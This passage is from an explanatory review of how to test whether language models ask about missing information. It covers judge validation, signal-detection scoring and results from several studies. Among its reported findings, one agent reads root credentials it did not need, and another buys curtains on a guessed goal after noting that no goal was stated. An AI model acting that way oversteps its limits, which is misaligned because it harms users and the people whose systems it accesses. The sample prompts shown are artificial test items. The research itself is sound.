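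Written reasoning is still worth scoring separately when the tester can see it. Yan and colleagues told models to put their reasoning and their answer in separate parts of the reply. GPT-4o mentioned the hidden problem in 40.9% of its reasoning but only 17.7% of its answers. Most of this gap came from contradictory pages. When the instruction mentioned an absent object, the case closest to a missing-object command, the figures were 39.0% and 34.0%. The format also lowered GPT-4o's answer score, which was 35.4% without it. A tester should therefore study reasoning in a separate run.

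### Checking a model judge

A set of 240 prompts with five repeats in two conditions produces 2,400 replies, so most testers will want a language model to act as judge and label them. Splitting the work into two passes helps. In the first pass, the judge gets only the reply and marks whether it contains a question, an answer, an assumption or a refusal, so it can't mark a question as present just because the prompt called for one. In the second pass, the judge also gets the prompt, the removed text and the expected question from the frame's record, which it needs to recognise a silent assumption or a question with the wrong target.

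At least two people should code a sample of the replies without seeing the judge's codes or the model's name. The sample needs enough replies with each code, because overall agreement can be high even when the judge does poorly on a rare code. If the tester picks equal numbers of replies from each code, they have to weight the overall agreement by how common each code is in the full results.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's study shows why people need to check a model judge's scoring. Their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, coded every reply three times under differently worded instructions. The three sets of codes agreed with a kappa of 0.75, but when one person coded 105 replies, the kappa between that person's codes and the judge's final codes was only 0.56. The first figure measures the judge's consistency, which doesn't guarantee that its codes are correct.

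Most of the disagreements were about the category for safe help in place of a harmful request, which a stress set doesn't need. The judge did much better on clarification, finding 14 of the 15 replies that the person had coded that way. It also gave this code to at least three replies that the person had coded differently, so the tester should check both for clarifications the judge missed and for replies it wrongly coded as clarification.

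Replies that combined an answer and a question caused some of these errors. One such reply gave instructions for hanging a picture and then asked about the wall and the frame. The person coded it as clarification, but the judge coded it as an answer, which was right under the study's rule because the model had already acted. Human coders therefore need written rules and practice examples too, and the tester should measure how well they agree with each other before using them to assess a judge.

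Small errors by the judge make a model look worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Suppose a model really asks on 70% of missing prompts and 12% of supplied ones, and the judge miscodes 5% of replies in each direction. The measured rates will be about 68% and 16%.

### Hit rates, false alarms and bias

Suppose two invented models each receive the 120 missing and 120 supplied prompts once, with asking permitted:

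| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when information is missing | 108 of 120 | 84 of 120 |
| Asks when information is supplied | 48 of 120 | 14 of 120 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 79% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.53 | 1.72 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.51 | +0.33 |

A set without controls would contain only the first row, and model A would rank first by 20 points. The results would not show that A also asks 48 people for something they have already provided.

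Accuracy is the share of all 240 prompts that the model handles correctly, by asking when it should or not asking when it shouldn't. A scores (108 + 72)/240, or 75%, and B scores (84 + 106)/240, or 79%. B is ahead only because the set has equal numbers of complete and incomplete prompts. If the tester adds the 120 versions with irrelevant text, and each model asks about them as often as about the missing versions, A's accuracy rises to 80% and B's falls to 76%. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether models accept false claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy because the mix of items depends on the sampling and not on the model. The test set also can't be used to estimate how often prompts are incomplete in real traffic.

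Signal detection theory offers a measure that doesn't depend on the mix. It separates how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt from how readily it asks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it in the same way to a model's decisions about whether to act. The two quantities are:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so *z*(0.5) = 0. About 90% lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so *z*(0.9) = 1.28. In the same way, *z*(0.4) = −0.25. For model A, *d*′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and *c* is −½(1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.51. For model B, *z*(0.70) = 0.52 and *z*(0.117) = −1.19. Using the unrounded values, *d*′ is 1.72 and *c* is +0.33.

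These formulas assume, as a simplification, that each prompt gives the model some amount of evidence that information is missing, and that the model asks whenever that amount exceeds a fixed cut-off. The amounts for missing prompts follow one normal curve and those for supplied prompts follow another, with the same spread. *d*′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and a *d*′ of 0 means the model asks equally often on both kinds of prompt. *c* is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the means. It is negative when the model asks readily and positive when it tends not to ask.

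The same approach can predict how often a model would ask if it became more or less willing to do so. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which models how people recognise items they have seen before, writes the two rates as Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*), where Φ is the inverse of *z*. If model A kept its *d*′ of 1.53 but became as reluctant to ask as B, it would ask on about 67% of missing prompts and 14% of supplied ones. These rates are close to B's 70% and 12%, so the two models differ almost entirely in their willingness to ask.

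A stress set can easily break the assumptions behind *d*′. If a missing text is obvious and a missing earlier format is not, the evidence won't follow a single normal curve, so the tester should also report the rates for each prompt type. *d*′ also reflects only what the model does, so a model that recognises every gap but almost never mentions one will have a low *d*′.

The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of questions and 1 to the number of prompts, for both rates. A model that asks on all 120 missing prompts then has a rate of 120.5/121 and a *z* of 2.64. With 40 prompts, the same perfect record gives a *z* of 2.25, so a *d*′ from one prompt type isn't comparable with a *d*′ from the whole set. When every model asks on nearly all the missing prompts, differences in *d*′ come only from false alarms. *Reality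 Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in its own results. Separating such models would require harder prompts.

### How precise the scores are

Even if the prompts are a fair sample of the requests the author has in mind, another 120 would give a slightly different hit rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI from humans, uses Wilson intervals to express this uncertainty. For a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95% interval is

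[*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *k*²/*n*), with *k* = 1.96.

For 108 of 120, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. It extends further below 90% than above it, as it should for a rate that can't exceed 100%.

The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same frame are not. The missing and irrelevant versions of a frame end with the same message, so a model that asks on one will probably ask on the other. If model A asks on 216 of these 240 incomplete prompts, the formula gives a narrower interval, 86% to 93%. But if A always treats the two versions alike, the second 120 replies add no information, so the interval should still be 83% to 94%. Repeated runs of one prompt cause the same problem.

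A bootstrap by frame avoids this. The tester draws 120 frames at random from the original 120, allowing the same frame to come up more than once, and keeps all the versions and repeats of each frame together. The tester then recalculates the scores, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If some frames are near-copies, the tester should draw them as a group.

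An interval is especially important when comparing *d*′. Model B's lead over A is only 0.18. Even if all the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.35 to +0.72, so the test can't show which model distinguishes the prompts better. It does show that A asks more readily than B, since the difference in *c* is 0.85, with an interval from about 0.58 to 1.12.

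### What a system prompt changes

Telling model B in a system prompt to ask when anything is unclear would probably raise its 70% hit rate, but it might also raise its false-alarm rate.

Gupta and Tanwisuth studied this trade-off in safety tests, where models chose whether to refuse a request. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or clarifying unclear ones, and tried them on 13 models. The prompts mainly changed the models' bias. Average *c* was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with the prompts that favoured refusing. Average *d*′ varied much less consistently, and most differences between the eight priorities were too small to be reliable.

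More explicit instructions had a similar effect. Average *c* was 0.51 with vague prompts, 0.44 with explicit prompts, and 0.36 with explicit prompts that included a rule for uncertain cases, so the models became more willing to refuse. Average *d*′ did not differ reliably across the three (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41), so there was no clear sign that the models got better at choosing what to refuse.

This may not hold for asking. A model that avoids asking questions by default could show a large *d*′ only when told it may ask. In the study, prompts about clarification raised the share of replies that asked for it from 32% under the other prompts to 47%. But the study didn't report how many of those questions were necessary, so the increase could reflect better judgement, greater willingness to ask, or both. A tester can find out which applies to a particular model by running a stress set with controls,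 with and without the new system prompt, and comparing both *d*′ and *c*.

How often an agent asks about vague instructions and how accurately it judges when to ask also need separate scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both in *CLEAT*, which presents a method for training agents to ask when the answer is likely to improve the result. On a set of vague and clear instructions, the trained agent asked about 85.6% of the vague ones. Its judgement accuracy, which also gives credit for going ahead on the clear ones, was 84.0%. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but had quite different accuracies, because some asked about clear instructions much more often than others.

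Even with these two figures, a reader can't work out the false-alarm rate without knowing what share of the instructions was vague. If half were vague, the agent would have asked unnecessarily on about 18% of the clear ones. If nine in ten were vague, it would have done so on about 31%. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate directly avoids the problem.

### Adding a second turn

A question helps the user only if the model can use the answer. To test this, the tester sends the removed text as the next message whenever the model replies to a missing prompt with a question. In the frame that begins "Same format as last time.", for example, the tester pastes in the user's last report once the model asks for it. The model should then present the new visitor figures in the same format. It might instead copy the old figures, or describe the format without filling it in.

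The supplied version of the frame shows how much of any failure is due to the task itself. Suppose model B asks for the missing information on 84 prompts and, after the answer, gets 63 of them right. If it got 76 of the same 84 frames right when the prompt included the information from the start, then in at least 13 frames it could do the task but failed when the information came as a reply.

Ali and colleagues added such a turn to the colour game. A person answered all 116 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's questions, giving a clearer description of the grid whenever the question was irrelevant. The model chose the right grid in 90 of these rounds before the exchange and in 86 afterward. The drop is too small to mean much, but the answers clearly didn't produce the expected improvement. The model's average confidence rose from 87% to 90%.

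Pasting in the exact text gives the model the easiest test of whether it uses an answer, because real users often reply indirectly. In one of the CLEAT examples, a travel agent's user wants "the same airline logo on every plane." Before training, the model copied this wording into its flight search, which made the search malformed. After training, it chose an itinerary with a single airline. Huang and colleagues selected this example, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. A tester could write a direct and an indirect answer for each frame and compare the results.

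If the model asks about the wrong thing, the tester should answer only that question. After "Formal or informal?", the tester can reply "Either is fine", still without attaching the text. A model that then asks for the text has recovered after one extra turn, while one that writes a notice in a neutral tone has made the same silent assumption it would have made without asking.

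## How models have behaved on constructed sets

There is no published set of the three prompt types, so the evidence comes from related sets of factual questions, research queries, software issues, logic problems and computer tasks. Most of the missing information in these sets is harder to notice than in a bare command such as "Summarise.", so a model that rarely asks about it might still ask when given a bare command.

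### Asking by default

Su and Cardie drew their 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, an older question-answering set whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. The models rarely asked for clarification, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so noticeably more often on the ambiguous questions than on the clear ones (2.3% against 0.2%). Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones.

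The models were also poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones when told to judge them. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 15% and 6%. *d*′ is only about 0.5 for both, and none of the ten models reached 0.7. Some of this may be due to the labels, since a question that annotators marked as clear can still have a second reading.

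*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* gives figures for research agents, using gaps modelled on real ones. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks. Their first attempts at a query often lacked its scope (such as a period, place or population), exact technical terms, or preferences about the answer. A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from complete queries in three benchmarks. The agents' instructions didn't mention that a query might be incomplete. These are the ranges across the three benchmarks when a query had lost all such details:

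| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The answers to these queries scored 26% to 65% lower on how well they met the original request. Their citations were as accurate as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. One original query asked about the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu-8B wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

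But the shortened query is a complete question, and another user could have meant exactly that. Answering it without comment may be reasonable, so the last column overstates how often the agents went wrong.

In three of four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap in the prompt. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Agents probably state them when the gap is large, as the paper suggests, and the score doesn't count the benefit of letting the user correct a wrong guess.

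### Which gaps prompt a question

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang and colleagues compared kinds of gap on the same tasks. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and made six incomplete versions of each. These omit or blur the goal (what to produce), the context (such as which sources to use) or the constraints (such as what the agent may not open). They tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, along with GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. The averages cover 2,880 runs per row:

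| What the agent lacked | Asked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, blurred | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, blurred | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, blurred | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
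| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The 0% in the last row comes largely from the scoring. The agents finished as many tasks as they did when given complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule the agent hadn't been told about. A person given the same request would often have broken it too. Still, some of the material should have made an agent hesitate. For example, when asked to create a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 read a packet of root credentials that it didn't need.

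Agents asked most often when they didn't know what to produce, and least often when they lacked a rule. An agent can do the work without the rule, and nothing in the request shows that the rule exists. Agents also asked more often when the goal was missing than when it was vague. This fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that vague wording encourages confident guesses, while a complete deletion is easier to notice. It counts against Huang and colleagues' view, in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, that ambiguity is easier to detect than a missing fact.

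Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-BENCH*, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually failed the task. To estimate how agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average on the complete version. With the goal missing, this raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the blurred version's 31.6%. With constraints missing, success rises only to 3.2%, because few agents asked. The estimate assumes that one reply would supply everything the agent lacked.

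The missing-context tasks are the closest of these to "Summarise." and "Fix this.", since the agent is told roughly what to do but not what to do it to. However, the agent can search a workspace, while a model in an empty chat can only ask or guess. Agents used about 55% more tokens on the missing-context tasks than on complete ones, possibly because they were looking for the right source.

Models seem especially likely to miss unstated scope. When a research query lacked only its scope, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification at most 1.7% of the time. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that when models explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to scope less often than people did, and more often to a name shared by several people or things. The scope is ambiguous in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", for example, because the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

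For deictic references, the Minecraft dialogues of Madge and colleagues offer one suggestive example. When an instruction mentioned "the previous one", a model asked which of two things the speaker meant and named both. But the model had been told to ask about anything unclear, so the example shows only that it could ask such a question.

### How surrounding material discourages questions

Models often receive other material along with a request, and this can make an incomplete request look complete. Su and Cardie repeated their test with relevant Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The share of ambiguous questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie conclude that the passages widened the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Their figures only partly support this, because six of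 the ten models also became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 80% of them without the passages and 62% with them. For those six models, the passages reduced both recognition and asking, perhaps because a passage that contains an answer makes the question look settled.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, removed the task altogether. They took 400 moments from the middle of sessions in a household text game, a science game and a simulated online shop, and replaced the description of the task with "xxxx". The model could still see the earlier actions and the current state, and its instructions allowed it to reply with either an action or a question. Each model replied ten times at each moment. The first three columns of figures show how often it asked about the task, and nearly all its other replies were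 actions. The last column shows how many of its actions in the shop came with an acknowledgement that the task was missing or unclear:

| Model | Asked, household game | Asked, science game | Asked, shop | Shop actions that acknowledged the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.7% | 63.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.5% | 56.7% | 3.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 72.8% |
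| Qwen3-32B | 8.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 48.5% |

In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the user's goal, reasoned that it wouldn't have clicked on grey unless the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains.

The models acted more readily when the earlier steps suggested what to do next. In the household game, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its replies when the next step was obvious, such as after picking up a phone and walking to a closed safe. It acted in only 28.9% of its replies when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

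Not all of these actions were mistakes, because opening a safe would suit many possible tasks. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the gap and acted anyway, about 61% of its actions in the science game and all of them in the shop depended on the missing goal. GPT-5.6-Sol's 1.4% isn't good evidence that it failed to notice the gap, because it typically returned only about 100 characters of analysis, while DeepSeek returned about 3,000.

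Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing a continuity instruction. An agent with half-finished work and no stated goal is in much the same position as a model that receives "Continue." after text that may or may not be what the user means. If Liu and colleagues are right about the influence of context, models should ask for clarification less often in that case than when they receive "Continue." in an empty chat. The irrelevant versions of the 120 frames could test this, because they put other text before the same message.

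### What permission to ask changes

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether encouragement leads models to ask at the right times. They used 500 real software issues that annotators had judged complete, and had GPT-4o write a short, vague version of each. An agent received one version or the other, with one of three instructions. The neutral one said that it could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check carefully that it had all the necessary information, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate:

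| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56%, 8% | 58%, 10% | 82%, 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19%, 0% | 91%, 24% | 90%, 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3%, 0% | 10%, 2% | 34%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69%, 30% | 17%, 8% | 6%, 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43%, 46% | 91%, 95% | 94%, 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 better at choosing when to ask. Its hit rate rose and its false-alarm rate fell, so *d*′ went from about 1.6 to about 2.8. Llama 3.1 only became more willing to ask, and its *d*′ stayed near zero. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding about refusals, that system prompts mainly change bias, therefore only partly applies to asking, and one model's response to an instruction doesn't reliably predict another's.

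These hit rates cover only questions in the first three turns. The two versions of an issue were also easy to tell apart, because the short ones usually left out the code and error messages. When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, the models almost never asked any.

The harness can affect how often a model asks as much as the prompt's wording does. In *AM-BENCH*, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model asked in 47% of incomplete runs with the NullClaw harness but only 3% with OpenClaw. GPT-5.6-Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%). On average, agents using NullClaw asked 17 percentage points more than the others on incomplete tasks but only 6 points more on complete ones, so the difference is probably more than a general readiness to ask. Huang and colleagues don't isolate which feature of the harness caused it.

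### Asking for enough

Some prompts lack more than one piece of information. "Same format as last time.", for example, can lack both the earlier format and the new content. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* studies such cases with MT-InfoSeek, a collection of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Huang and colleagues measure each gap by *k*, the smallest number of missing facts guaranteed to settle the answer.

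Suppose an animal can swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it has gills, it is the shark. If not, the model also needs to know whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers to tell the other three apart. So *k* is 3, although a lucky answer can end the search after one question.

The researchers give separate scores for whether the facts a model has collected determine the answer and whether its answer is right. A model that stops too early and guesses correctly therefore gets no credit for its search. This matters because guesses are often right. On an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in roughly 60–70% of cases from the incomplete description alone.

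In the logic problems, models had to say how many facts were missing, choosing from zero to four or "not sure". Accuracy was below 50% when two or more were missing. With two missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. In the same test, models mistook only 0.6% of incomplete problems for complete ones. But asking how many facts are missing strongly suggests that some are, so that figure is weak evidence of whether a model would notice a gap unprompted.

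Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only modestly. When a model's first question was not useful but its second was, it went on to collect enough information almost as often as when its first question was useful. The difference was at most 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models. A test that ends after the first question would not measure this ability to recover. Success depended more on persistence when more facts were missing. The correlation across models between the number of turns and success rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 in the harder problems.

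More questions don't always lead to a better result. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the shortened software issues, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they solved similar shares of the issues. Claude looked through the code first and asked only what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user was unlikely to know.

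The answers helped every model, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its normal success rate, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

When a prompt leaves out only one detail, a model can make its question easy to answer by including its best guess. In the block game from *When Contextual Inference Fails*, a speaker asked for four green blocks and then for blue ones, without saying how many. GPT-5.1 asked how many blue blocks to use and whether the stack should also be four blocks tall, so the speaker could answer yes.

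### Chats, agents and newer models

The agents in these studies asked more often than the chat models, but the comparison isn't fair. The chat figures come from the old models Su and Cardie tested, which were instructed to answer. Most of the agents ran on newer models, and some were explicitly allowed to ask. Agents also have more ways to avoid asking, since they can search files or take a small step and see what happens. A fair comparison would give the same model the same incomplete request both in a chat and as an agent, and none of the studies did this.

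Comparisons between models are safer within a single study. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on about 56% of the shortened issues, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5 on about 19%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves complete issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

*AM-BENCH* also shows that performance with complete instructions is a poor guide to performance with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models did best of the five with complete instructions but worst, on average, with incomplete ones. Unanswered questions could account for part of that drop, but the smaller GPT-5.6 model asked questions in 6.8% of runs with incomplete instructions, the lowest rate of the five.

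None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their rates can't be used as current ones. The variation between models seems more likely to last, since models of similar ability behaved very differently in the same test.

### Why models notice a gap and don't ask

One possible reason is that guessing is sometimes sensible. In Su and Cardie's test, the models correctly answered an average of 46% of the ambiguous questions and 54% of the clear ones, so the benchmark gave them little reason to ask. A user whose trivia question is misread can also rephrase it in seconds. This explanation is much weaker for a long research report, and it fails for the curtains, where a wrong guess costs the user money and asking would have taken a few seconds.

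Instructions to finish the task explain some, but not all, of the remaining failures to ask. Su and Cardie told their models to answer, and the models in *Ambig-SWE* hardly asked until their instructions mentioned asking. But Qwen 3 Coder still didn't ask when told that asking was critical, and the agents that received "xxxx" could choose between acting and asking every time.

Training is the remaining possible explanation. Su and Cardie suggest, but didn't test, that developers reward models for answers that look helpful. Herlihy and colleagues had made a similar argument. Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation for agents, which developers often train to reproduce recorded sessions. An agent can often predict the next recorded action from the previous ones without consulting the task.

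To test this, they trained seven open models on such sessions, all with complete task descriptions. As training went on, the models generally paid less attention to the words of the task, and they became more likely to repeat the recorded action when the researchers swapped in a different task that it no longer fitted. One model restated that two phones belonged in the safe and then put a phone in a drawer. The swap is stronger evidence than the attention measurements because it tests what the model does. It shows that training can weaken a model's reliance on the task, though the researchers didn't measure whether the trained models asked fewer questions.

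Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They gave open models complete and incomplete questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench, with a warning that information might be missing. They counted any reply that did not give a direct answer as abstention, including a clarifying question, a hedge or "I don't know".

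The reasoning models abstained less reliably than ordinary chat versions from the same families. They also tended to write more on incomplete questions than on complete ones, whereas the 83 people in a comparison study spent about the same time on both. The models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept working on the problem.

The researchers then trained four small reasoning models with a reward for stopping at that point:

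*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *accuracy* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *accuracy* is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that identifies missing information. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in MT-InfoSeek.) Suppose a model first identifies the missing information in sentence 5. It scores 0.92 if it abstains after sentence 6, 0.63 if it abstains after sentence 20, and 0.13 if it guesses after sentence 20.

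After this training, the models abstained on more of the questions that called for it, by an average of about 15 or 18 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). Their accuracy on complete questions, where an unnecessary refusal counts as a wrong answer, fell by only about 3 points, so they probably didn't improve just by abstaining more often on everything. Their reasoning also became 44% shorter.

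A simpler reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, so the gain doesn't depend on the penalty for long reasoning. Both rewards give credit for declining to answer an incomplete question, which supports the view that models guess partly because training has rewarded them for answering.

The comparison between reasoning and chat versions is weaker evidence, because the two may differ in other ways. The training results come from models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Because abstention includes refusals, the gain doesn't show that the models learned to ask. In the problem about Janet's eggs, a model that replied "I can't answer this" would score as well as one that asked how many eggs she started with.

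## Whether a model detects missing information or familiar wording

A model can do well on a stress set by responding to familiar wording without checking whether information is missing. "Fix this." and "Translate into French." are short and easy to recognise, so training can teach a model to answer such phrases with a question. The model might then ask for the missing material even when a user has pasted in a broken function and written "Fix this." underneath.

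Matched controls address much of this objection because every version of a frame ends with the same message. A model that reacts only to the wording of that message will ask equally often in every version, so its *d*′ will be zero no matter how high its hit rate is.

*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of contrast to train a model. One of its questions about images is "When was this photo taken, the first or second half of the year?" The answer depends on where the photographer was. One version of the question adds this missing context, and another adds irrelevant context. Both are longer than the original, so the model can't simply learn that longer questions are complete.

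Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, keep the question fixed. In one conversation, the assistant has just written one sentence about a helicopter and one about a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Only the helicopter can fly, so the model should answer. In another, the assistant has also mentioned an owl, so "it" could refer to the helicopter or the owl.

There is weak evidence that models take context into account by default. When Su and Cardie attached Wikipedia passages to their questions, most models reduced their requests for clarification more sharply for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The evidence is weak because the models rarely asked for clarification in either case.

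### Four further checks

Controls leave two doubts. A model may have learned a rule that fits these frames and little else, and all the frames end in a short message. Four checks address these doubts, and the two explanations predict different results for each:

| Check | If the model detects missing information | If the model reacts to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with a classifier that sees only the final message | The model separates complete from incomplete prompts much better | The model does no better |
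| Tune the model on two prompt types and test it on the third | It asks more on incomplete prompts of the third type, but not on their controls | Its rate of asking stays the same, or rises on both |
| Add complete prompts that look incomplete | It does the task | It asks for something it already has |
| Add long, polished prompts that lack one decisive fact | It asks for the fact | It assumes a value and answers |

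In the 120 frames, the classifier must give the same verdict on every version of a frame, so it can't beat chance at separating prompts with missing information from prompts that supply it. The check is more useful for sets whose complete and incomplete prompts have different wording. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the words in them. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

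The classifier scored 0.94 on SelfAware, which mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that nobody can settle, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" A model could do well on that set by recognising a style of question. The classifier scored 0.24 on SUM, where each unanswerable maths problem is a lightly edited copy of an answerable one. That score is below chance, probably because the classifier was trained on one version of a problem and predicted the same label for the other.

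For the second check, a developer might tune a model on missing-object commands and deictic references, then test it on continuity instructions and their controls. The controls are needed because all three types are short, so a model could learn to question any short request. That would raise its hit rate on "Same format as last time." without improving its judgement.

Here is an example for the third check, sent in an empty chat with no attachment:

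> Fix this: "Pleese see the atached report."

One prompt says "Fix this" and gives a sentence that mentions an attached report. The prompt has no attachment, but the model doesn't need one, because the sentence to correct is in the prompt. The right reply is the corrected sentence, "Please see the attached report." A model that reacts to phrases like "Fix this" or to the mention of an attachment will ask the user to upload the report.

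The last check needs a prompt that gives no hint of a gap:

> I'm organising the repainting of our village hall before the summer fair, and I'd like to order the paint this afternoon. The main room is 12 metres long and 8 metres wide. It has four windows and two doors, each 2 square metres. We're painting all four walls but not the ceiling, and they need two coats. Each tin covers 60 square metres with one coat. How many tins should I order?

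The height of the walls is missing. The answer is three tins if they are 2.5 metres high, four if they are 3 metres high and five if they are 4 metres high, and a village hall's walls could be any of these heights. The control adds "and 3 metres high" to the second sentence. Huang and colleagues, who removed facts from logic problems, point out that users can rarely know what information a model lacks. The person ordering the paint probably thinks this message is complete.

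A model could fail this check even if it doesn't rely on wording in short prompts, because a missing height is harder to notice than a missing text. Passing is stronger evidence that the model detects missing information, since the prompt has none of the familiar phrases.

### Signals inside the model

If a model can detect missing information, its internal activity should differ between complete and incomplete prompts, and the difference shouldn't depend on the vocabulary of one dataset. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They used six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and took the reading at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then applied each probe, without retraining, to other datasets:

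| Trained on | Tested on | Score across models |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the datasets | The same dataset | 0.94–0.98 on average |
| Maths problems with a missing fact | Another set of such problems | 0.77–0.97 |
| Questions whose answer is missing from a passage | Another set of such questions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths problems or passage questions | The other kind | 0.17–0.94 |
| Questions that nobody can settle (SelfAware) | Maths problems (SUM) | 0.46–0.57 |

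Probes transfer well between datasets with the same kind of gap. Transfer between maths problems that lack a fact and passages that lack an answer depends heavily on the model, the dataset and the network layer. A signal for missing objects might likewise fail on missing earlier work, so it is worth running the second check rather than assuming that one prompt type represents the others.

Vocabulary can't explain the strong results in the maths and passage sets, where the probes beat the word-based classifier by 0.44 to 0.72. As a control for the unsettled questions, where the word-based classifier did well, Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the internal activity that the words could predict and trained new probes on the rest. Probes for SelfAware still scored 0.81–0.92, so wording accounted for only part of the signal.

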